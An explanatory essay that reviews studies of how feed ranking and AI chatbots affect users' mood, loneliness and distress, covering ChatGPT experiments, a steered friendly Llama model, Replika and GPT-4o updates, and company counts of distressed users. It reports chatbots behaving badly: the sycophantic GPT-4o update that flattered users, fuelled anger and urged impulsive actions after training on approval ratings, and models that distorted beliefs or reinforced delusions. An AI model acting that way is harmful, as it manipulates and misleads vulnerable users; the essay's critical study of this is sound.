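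The new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations on average but had no significant effect on wellbeing. The team measured wellbeing with five questions from the World Health Organization about feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life.

People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, when asked whether, for example, they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively. The ranking that added news made these reports worse by 0.068 SD, even though it was one of the two that clearly reduced hostility. Stray and colleagues point to earlier research in which negative news caused negative emotions. So a company that adjusted its feed to reduce political hostility, and measured only hostility, could make the feed less pleasant without knowing it.

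One question in the experiment's in-feed surveys asked whether reading the platform that day made the person feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". The answers didn't differ significantly between the rankings. The surveys were much less sensitive than the measurements that showed five-point changes on X, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Each weekly survey asked one of five questions at random, so a participant would get the emotion question about once every five weeks, and few people answered. The survey appeared on whichever platform the person opened first and wasn't linked to a hostile post. It also combined three emotions in a single question.

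Phones probably diluted all of these effects. The team recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. For someone at that minimum, the extension changed less than a third of the feed. If changing the whole feed would have improved that person's wellbeing by 0.10 SD, and the effect is proportional, the experiment would have improved it by 0.03 SD. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, which also made small effects harder to detect.

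The extensions that reordered feeds scored only text, and the one that Stray and colleagues used left videos in place if they had no captions. Neither of the earlier Twitter and X studies tested a feed made up mainly of videos, such as TikTok's, where viewers may react to faces or music that the captions don't describe.

Changing a few thousand feeds also gives nobody a reason to write differently. If X moved hostile posts down for everyone, the people who write them would get fewer replies and might soften their tone or leave. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to have larger benefits than their experiment did. That seems likely for hostility, but it's a guess for mood, because nobody knows what those people would write instead.

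### When the platform changes its ranking during a study

Outside researchers can't control the platform's algorithm, and the company can change it during a study without telling them. Working with the company doesn't remove the problem. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had introduced temporary measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, while the chronological-feed trial was running. The ranked feed in the comparison therefore differed from Facebook's usual one.

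Random assignment doesn't solve this. Suppose, with invented figures, that Facebook's usual ranking lowers mood by 0.05 SD compared with a chronological feed, and that the temporary measures reduce this effect to 0.02 SD. A trial that runs while they are in force will find 0.02 SD, which is correct for those weeks but less than half the effect in an ordinary year. The objection doesn't show that the trial would have found an effect at another time, but it limits what can be concluded from the trial about Facebook's usual ranking. It concerns political outcomes and misinformation, but it would apply equally to a trial that measured mood.

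X has changed since both studies of its feed. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, who confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured posts likely to get replies. This can reward ragebait, which is content designed to make people angry, because an angry reply is still a reply. In a study of Japanese X, *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), 52% of replies to ragebait were negative, compared with 21% of replies to other posts. (Those figures cover only people who chose to reply, so they don't show how the average reader felt.)

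According to Bier, X dealt with this in the summer of 2026 by giving predicted replies much more weight when the post came from a friend, and ragebait fell about tenfold. If so, X did to everyone's feed roughly what Piccardi and colleagues had done to a few hundred people's, with a cut of about 90% compared with their 91%, though the two definitions of a bad post differ. Bier's figure doesn't measure how users felt.

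## The OpenAI and MIT studies of ChatGPT use

Researchers can use a browser extension to copy a volunteer's feed, but only the company that runs a chatbot can look across millions of its private conversations. OpenAI did so in late 2024, and it also ran a month-long experiment with the MIT Media Lab. The same eleven researchers, four of them at OpenAI, wrote the papers on both studies.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for signs of emotion in more than 3 million conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks.

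Neither study was mainly about mood. The experiment's four main outcomes were how lonely people felt, how much contact they had with family and friends, how emotionally dependent they were on ChatGPT, and whether their use of it showed signs of addiction, which the papers call problematic use. These don't directly measure mood, since someone can see less of their friends without feeling worse. Participants also rated how pleasant they felt after each day's conversation, but the preregistered questions concerned the four main outcomes.

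### Finding emotional conversations without reading them

To protect users' privacy, nobody at OpenAI read the conversations. Instead, a language model answered a fixed set of 25 questions about them with yes, no or unsure. Phang and colleagues call each question a classifier. One is whether the chatbot has used a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie", and another is whether the user seems distressed when the chatbot is unavailable.

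Five broad classifiers first check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 are narrower, and each runs only if a related broad classifier returns a yes. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content, but when the broad classifiers miss a conversation, the narrower ones never check it. For example, if ChatGPT calls someone "sweetie" while explaining a recipe and no broad classifier flags the conversation, the pet name isn't counted.

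Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of OpenAI's own example conversations and compared the classifiers' results with survey answers from about 400 users. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support. The classifiers therefore detect real differences between users, but this comparison doesn't show how many emotional conversations they miss. Measuring that would require people to read and label a sample. Conversations from the experiment would be a good place to start, because the participants had consented to close analysis of them.

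Longer conversations can also be more likely to be wrongly counted as emotional. In the experiment, a conversation counted as emotional if any single message in it triggered a classifier. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in a hundred, a conversation of 5 messages would have about a 5% chance of being counted by mistake, and one of 50 messages about a 40% chance, so talkative people would look more emotional through errors alone. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this. For the 3 million conversations on the platform, the model classified each conversation as a whole, so errors could not accumulate message by message.

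Even a perfect classifier would detect only emotional expression. It would miss the distress of a user who asks only for help with a spreadsheet, and it might well label a novelist as lonely for drafting a lonely character's diary. The analysis also excluded every conversation that wasn't in English.

### A small group with most of the emotional use

The platform study covered people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud. Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of these people with "power users", who were among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and they triggered some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

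The survey showed much smaller differences. Of the 4,076 people who answered, 1,743 were power users, who were only slightly more likely than the others to call ChatGPT a friend. Most people in both groups didn't. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and voice mode had at first been available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many people who never used the website.

The central finding is that most of about 6,000 power users, who mostly spoke English, rarely triggered most of the classifiers, for example in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues warn that an average across the whole platform may hide any effect on such a small group, and they recommend studying the heaviest users separately.

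That is good advice, but the top tenth here is about 600 people, picked from users who were already extreme, so we can infer little from them about what share of all ChatGPT users turn to it for comfort. Even if a few people account for most of the emotional use, they may not suffer most of the harm. Someone who has one emotional conversation with ChatGPT a year, on the night of a bereavement, may be more affected than someone who calls it "darling" every morning.

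Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time. The share of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell for most of them and rose for a minority. Part of the fall may come from how people entered the study, because they qualified by having an exceptionally talkative day. If that day was also exceptionally emotional, later days would look calmer by comparison. The rises are just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI's records don't show whether they were caused by the chatbot or by events in users' lives, such as the end of a marriage.

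Platform data can be misleading about whether voice makes users more emotional. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as typed ones did. But when the experiment assigned people to voice or text, voice users showed no clear increase in emotional conversation, and the chatbot's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

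### Four weeks with an assigned version of ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues assigned participants to one of nine conditions. A third typed, a third used a voice mode with a professional, rather distant personality, and a third used a voice mode with a more engaging one. Within each group, some people got a daily prompt for a personal conversation, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got a prompt for a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and those who finished received $100.

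Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited did finish, so if ChatGPT made some participants miserable and they left, the results don't include them.

The published results have changed. In the March 2025 analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarise, people using either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than those typing, after adjusting for how long they had used ChatGPT. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of any condition on any of the four outcomes.

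The earlier results were doubtful anyway, because the assigned version may have affected how long people used ChatGPT. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. Suppose an engaging voice keeps all sorts of people talking for 20 minutes a day, while only the loneliest people type for that long. Comparing people who talked for 20 minutes with people who typed for 20 minutes would then make voice appear to reduce loneliness, even if it had no effect.

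The experiment had about 327 people in each mode, so it could easily have missed a difference between voice and text as small as the improvement in mood from leaving Facebook. The revised result therefore doesn't show that the two modes are equally good for people.

### Heavier users did worse

Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes, but a few used it for far longer. At the end of the month, the heaviest users had less contact with other people than at the start, were more dependent on ChatGPT, and showed more signs of problematic use. In the main regressions, people who spent more time with it were also lonelier. In the revised paper, Fang and colleagues still report consistently worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever version of it they had.

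The researchers randomised the version of ChatGPT and the topic, but participants chose how many extra minutes to spend talking to it, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. A participant whose boyfriend moved out in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, without either causing the other.

The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in people's social contact was −0.217, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who began with less social contact also used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Fang and colleagues adjusted for how sociable each person was at the start, but that doesn't correct for events during the study, such as a break-up. When Allcott and colleagues tested similar methods on Facebook users, some of the estimates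 had the wrong sign.

OpenAI could settle the question by randomly assigning how long volunteers can use ChatGPT, for example by limiting some to 10 minutes a day and letting others talk to it as long as they like.

### Nobody went without a chatbot

On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks, and they also socialised less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because all nine groups used it. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without a chatbot, among other things, if they repeated the experiment.

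In an invented example on the study's loneliness scale, which runs from 1 to 4, loneliness falls by 0.10 points in every group but would have fallen by 0.15 without ChatGPT, perhaps because people joined the study when they were lonelier than usual. ChatGPT has then made every group lonelier by 0.05 points, even though the data show only improvement. The real data showed signs of this kind of drift. On all four outcomes, high starting scores tended to fall and low ones tended to rise, which happens whenever extreme scores are partly due to chance.

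Participants first answered the questions about dependence and problematic use after a week of using ChatGPT, so these measures have no proper baseline and the results leave out any changes during that week.

### Turning a chatbot's friendliness up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's warmth affects people over time in a study of 2,028 British adults. They reported the study in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Most of the team worked at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

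They used Llama 3.1, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers. Such a model represents text as long lists of numbers, and the team found a pattern in those numbers that makes replies friendlier. They could then add or subtract it in any amount:

*adjusted state = normal state + λ × friendliness pattern*

At λ = 1, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Each participant talked to one of five versions of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics. About 89% of participants finished, a much higher rate than in the ChatGPT experiment.

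| Friendly versions compared with cold ones | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mood just after a conversation (0 to 100) | +2.53 | 1.37 to 3.69 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Emotional health combines questions about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health combines loneliness with contact with other people. The friendly versions cheered people up, but going by the printed trends, the benefit shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the last. Users of the friendly versions also grew more attached, and when conversations ended they felt sadder than users of the cold versions, by 6 points out of 100.

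The result for emotional health is the most useful one for a regulator. Its interval is narrow enough that an average effect as large as the 0.06 SD from leaving Facebook is unlikely in either direction. But the participants used ChatGPT for a few minutes a day, and the OpenAI data suggest that any harm may fall mainly on people who use it for hours.

Talking about personal matters left people with slightly worse emotional health than talking about politics (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). This could mean that the personal conversations did harm or that the political ones did good. To find out which, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the model only once. The people who had discussed politics for a month were 0.09 SD better off than this group, and those who had discussed personal matters were about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore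 think that personal conversations are more of a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

The comparison is weak because the team didn't randomly assign people to talk once or for a month. One of the printed figures is also wrong. The interval for the 0.09 estimate runs from 0.08 to 0.25, with a midpoint of about 0.17. The randomised result fits 0.09 better than 0.17, so the mistake is more likely to be in the interval.

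Over the course of the study, 23% of participants came to want to keep talking to the model more but enjoyed it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. Some people would show this pattern just because their answers vary from week to week, so the difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern.

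Attachment was strongest at a moderate λ of 0.5, and people liked the friendliest version less. The team also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily friendlier. The typical 2025 model was about as friendly as Llama at λ = 0.28. If the trend continues, companies will release models closer to the level of friendliness that produced the most attachment. Users won't be able to tell from their first impressions, because people enjoy a friendly model most at the beginning.

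### Comparisons with life as usual, a diary or a stranger

None of these experiments can show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues came closest with the trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks and became slightly less lonely than the comparison group. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik instead asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Fortune (2026) reports 12,365 participants.

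The people who had the conversations became lonelier, more isolated and less satisfied with life than the others, and they reported more depressive feelings. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the study's registry entry, defines isolation by measures such as meals eaten alone and meetings with friends. This is the best evidence so far that personal use of chatbots can make people feel worse, because the people who did more of it were chosen at random.

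This result applies to people who were asked to talk to a chatbot about their lives. People who choose to do so may benefit more. Having to go over one's problems every day might also lower anyone's mood, whether they talked to a chatbot or wrote in a notebook.

A smaller Canadian trial, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), did include a journal-writing group. Researchers assigned first-year students to text with a caring chatbot called Sam, to text with another first-year student they didn't know, or to write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, loneliness had fallen only among those texting a fellow student, by about 9% according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). But students did report less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. The trial had 296 students in three groups, according to beSpacific's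 *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, so it could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the chatbot.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports more favourable results. In one experiment, an AI companion eased loneliness as much as talking to another person did, and more than anything else the researchers tried. In another study in the paper, which followed people over time, the companion kept reducing their loneliness. Participants also underestimated how much it would help.

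These results may not conflict with the others as much as they seem to. If each conversation relieves loneliness for an hour, a study that measures loneliness straight afterwards will find a benefit every day, while a survey at the end of the month may find none. The same difficulty arose in measuring the anger that hostile posts on X caused. An hour's relief is still worth something, especially to a person with nobody else to talk to then. Its overall value depends on what the conversation replaces, and the Canadian students had a willing stranger to text only because the researchers had supplied one.

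### Surveys of people who use chatbots for company

Most research on AI companionship has only compared users with each other. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and found that those who used the characters for companionship reported lower wellbeing. The team, from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, included Jeffrey Hancock, who also co-authored Facebook's 2012 experiment.

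The study's estimate of companionship use also depends heavily on how the question is worded. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of the research, reports that only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51% described their character as something like a friend or partner. A company that counted affective use by asking people for their main purpose would miss most of the second group. The researchers also analysed 464,687 messages from 237 people who had agreed to share them, and used a statistical model to correct for ways these people may differ from the rest.

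*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a later study, surveyed Character.AI users twice. Sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with people. That explanation is plausible, but losing a close friend could produce the same pattern.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to find out whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. The researchers surveyed them once a quarter, according to 404 Media. The answer depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their chatbot use later felt lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

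Gallup has surveyed far more people, but only once. In November 2026, 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that Gallup had questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% had all used AI companions, they would be only about a fifth of users. So at least about four in five users had such a friendship, which suggests that AI companions are not mainly for people without friends. A single survey can't show whether the loneliness came before or after the chatbot use.

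### Testing for a slow change

A chatbot might also change people's mood too gradually for them to notice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift opinion in this way. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The study didn't measure mood, and slow effects on mood may not be as small, because a chatbot's tone is present in every reply while a policy comes up only occasionally.

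The design would work well for studying mood. A company could randomly assign volunteers to use a slightly warmer chatbot, a slightly gloomier one, or none for eight weeks. Outside researchers could ask everyone at random times of day how they felt. The volunteers would need to know beforehand that the chatbot's manner might vary, though not which version they had. Phang and colleagues also write that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to it.

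## Chatbot updates, withdrawals and companies' counts of distressed users

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 volunteers to test how a chatbot's warmth affects people. A company's update can change a chatbot's manner for hundreds of millions of people on a known date. An update resembles an experiment in that users don't choose when it happens, so if they feel worse the following week, their low mood can't be the reason they got the new version.

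Updates usually don't work as experiments because nearly everyone gets them at once, leaving no group on the old version for comparison. Much of the public evidence also comes from complaints, which can overrepresent users who loved the old version and post about it repeatedly, and which leave out users who never noticed the change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

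OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this got through. The company had checked the model in four ways:

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users, plus questions about suicide and health | Did not block the release |
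| Hands-on use by experts | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, amount of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's tests that could block a release tracked sycophancy. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite experts' vague unease.

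OpenAI's A/B test gave two versions of the model to different groups of users and compared the results. This was nearly the right experiment for measuring effects on mood, but OpenAI measured whether users liked the replies. The update had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval even if it has other faults.

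Data from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, show a similar pattern. The company looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or decisions, and Futurism reports that users rated these conversations more favourably than others. OpenAI also conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the British experiment, a friendly chatbot improved people's mood most at the start, and the benefit then shrank.

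OpenAI identified the problem after two days of monitoring early use, internal signals and user feedback. Late on Sunday, it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account includes no measurement of how users felt.

Measuring that afterwards would be hard. Everyone had the unmodified update from Friday until late on Sunday, and people's mood rises at weekends anyway. The previous weekend would be a poor comparison because it was Easter.

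### Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026).

ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% of them is still several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates how common attachment to GPT-4o was among the paying users who could select it. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

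*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the August protest through 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from 381 accounts, about four posts each. The posts are good evidence that some people grieved, and Lai's analysis suggests that people were also angry about losing the choice of model. But 381 accounts can't show how common grief was among hundreds of millions of users, and Lai notes that people may exaggerate grief for an audience.

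Other researchers compared the models themselves, which is easier than comparing users' moods because anyone can give two models the same message. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) analysed 2,100 responses from three OpenAI models and found no drop in the empathy that users said they missed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found three times as much negative behaviour per reply in GPT-4o as in GPT-5, after allowing for the strength of the behaviour. Both findings could be right, and users could still have felt worse after the switch, because losing a familiar model can hurt even if its replacement is safer.

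Tests with simulated users also measure the chatbot's behaviour rather than anyone's mood. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and people in crisis. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, though most still helped too readily with things like farewell notes.

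GPT-4o's launch may have mattered more than its withdrawal. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for mental health support and posts about becoming attached to it both began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. The team also designed a monitoring method and showed that it would have detected the rise by October 2024, half a year before the flattery scandal.

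To link such trends to updates, Dai and colleagues fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases:

*share of posts on a topic = starting level + sum of (change in slope at each release × days since that release)*

This is a simplified interrupted time series, and the team doesn't claim it proves causation. With twelve releases in three years, almost any change in trend would fall near one, and the model can only attribute changes to release dates. The posts also show what people thought was worth writing about, which isn't the same as how they felt. Even so, the method is cheap and doesn't need the company's help, so a regulator could use it to decide when to start asking questions.

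Other retirements also make the effect of the final withdrawal hard to isolate. OpenAI retired several other models on the same day in February and the GPT-5.1 models 26 days later, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Grief over a changed companion

The most detailed research on a chatbot update concerns Replika, an app that offers each user an AI friend or partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users now suggested changing the subject.

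*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) covers 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts rose from 93 a day before the update to 374 a day afterwards. A language model classified about 23 a day as negative before the update and 141 after, so the negative share rose from roughly 25% to 38%.

De Freitas and colleagues checked whether the jump could be seasonal. The share of negative posts hardly changed around the same date in 2022, and it fell slightly after a different Replika update in June 2023. Given these checks and the size of the jump, there is little doubt that the update caused the increase in negative posts.

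The posts don't show how the average user felt. They came from 3,784 people, about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active users that the paper gives for Replika. New complaints could also account for the entire rise in the negative share. If the usual 93 posts a day had stayed as negative as before, only 42% of the other 281 would have needed to be negative to produce the whole rise.

Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. When team members read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 tied it to losing the companion altogether. Of 100 posts related to serious mental health problems, 34 explicitly described such struggles, and nearly all of those blamed the changes to Replika. So some people were in distress, but the software's counts overstate how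 many.

On 24 March, Replika let existing users restore their old companions. A drop in negative posts after that would have been further evidence that the update caused them, but the data end in February.

The team also surveyed 101 users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close relative. Another 120 users imagined losing various things for good and rated how much they would mourn each one. On a scale up to 100, they rated their Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. The team recruited both groups from Replika's online communities, which probably attract its most devoted users.

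In an experiment, 320 users of AI companions imagined that the company had updated their app that day. The researchers randomly assigned them to a companion that had turned cold or one that hadn't changed, with or without the option of going back to the old version:

| Expected mourning | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

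An option to go back would therefore reduce mourning after a change. But when nothing had changed, the option raised expected mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. In a similar experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's language skills raised expected mourning from 13.9 to 21.4.

This is causal evidence about how people expect to feel, although De Freitas and colleagues call it causal evidence that updates harm users' mental health. People often predict their feelings badly, as participants did in the team's earlier research on loneliness.

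A larger study by De Freitas's team covers both Replika and the arrival of GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the team compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health.

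The Replika figure after the update matches the earlier paper's, but the figure before the update is about half as high (13% compared with 25%). The estimated jump for the same update therefore nearly doubles, from 13 percentage points to 25. The choice of posts or the way of scoring them must have changed, and either can affect the estimate as much as the update itself.

Users' grief after a chatbot is withdrawn is also weak evidence of whether it had been good for them. People feel worse for weeks after quitting smoking, but also after losing a good friend. To tell whether the chatbot had helped or harmed its users, researchers would have to follow them for months and know how they would have felt if they had kept it.

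### Counting users in distress

Companies can search all their users' conversations for signs of distress, even if the users never post about it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for a typical week. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users reported at the time in EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*.

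| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding these numbers together could count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

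OpenAI published the estimates alongside improvements to ChatGPT. It estimated that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's guidelines on these subjects. This figure measures the chatbot's behaviour, not users' distress, which could have risen or fallen at the same time.

In Anthropic's 2026 figures, as reported by The Decoder, about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Claude might, for example, confirm, without asking any questions, that a user's partner is manipulative. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for distorting value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for leading people to act in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

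These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's, because they measure how Claude's replies might affect a person, not the state the person is in. They are also rates per conversation, not per person. If each conversation has a 1 in 1,300 chance, someone who has 20 a week has about a 1.5% chance of at least one such conversation each week. Anthropic found that moderate and severe cases were becoming more common but couldn't determine why.

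### When half the flags are wrong

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results a lot. Suppose 1,000 people in a million (0.1%) are in crisis, and a classifier flags all of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000, which is 999 people. About half of its 1,999 flags are wrong, although it is right about 99.9% of users. The company would report a rate of 0.2%, twice the true one.

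Real classifiers miss cases too. In general:

*share flagged = share of true cases found × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)*

OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning was 0.15%. If this is simply the share of users flagged, and the classifier finds 80% of true cases, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would put the true rate at about 0.18%, or 1.4 million people. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would put it at about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. The announcement doesn't include the error rates needed to calculate the true rate.

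A more accurate classifier can make users' mental health appear to improve. If 0.1% of users are distressed and the classifier finds 80% of them, halving the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the share of users flagged from 0.18% to 0.13%. Measured distress falls by more than a quarter even though users feel no better. OpenAI says its future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

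The purpose of a classifier also affects its errors. Anthropic uses one to decide when to show Claude users a banner with crisis helplines, and it is designed to flag fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. That makes sense for a banner, because a novelist can ignore it, but the same classifier would be a poor way to count people at risk.

Clinicians could estimate the classifier's errors by reading random samples of conversations, if users agreed. Checking flagged conversations is fairly easy, but finding missed cases is much harder. If the classifier misses one user in 10,000, clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 10,000 unflagged users to find one such case.

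### The rate among people who don't use a chatbot

Even a perfect count of distressed users wouldn't show whether ChatGPT caused any of their distress. About 23.4% of US adults had a mental illness in the past year, according to a report that EMARKETER cites, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will include many people who are unwell. But that figure can't be compared directly with the count of distressed users, because it covers a whole year and includes many milder conditions.

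Estimating ChatGPT's effect on suicide risk requires comparing its users with similar people who don't use chatbots. Suppose 0.15% of ChatGPT users plan suicide in a given week. If the rate among the non-users is 0.10%, ChatGPT may be doing harm, and if it is 0.20%, ChatGPT may be preventing some suicides. Neither result would be conclusive, because people already in crisis may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

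A company can't get the missing rate from its own logs, since non-users have no conversations to search. Researchers would have to ask users and non-users the same questions. Since February 2026, Anthropic has let some outside researchers ask their own fixed questions about samples of Claude conversations. They could use this access to check a company's counts but not to find the missing rate, because everyone in the samples uses Claude.

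A change in the count after an update is just as ambiguous. People may confide more in a warmer chatbot, so the share of users who mention suicide could rise while the share who consider it stays the same. A chatbot that quickly refers people to a helpline might have the opposite effect.

### Releasing an update in stages

A company could learn much more by releasing an update to randomly chosen groups on different dates. It might give the new model to a third of users in March, another third in April and most of the rest in May, while keeping a random 2% on the old model until autumn. It would then ask samples from every group, at random times of day, how they felt.

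Facebook's arrival at US colleges was staggered in the same way, but there the elite colleges went first. Here chance would decide who waits.

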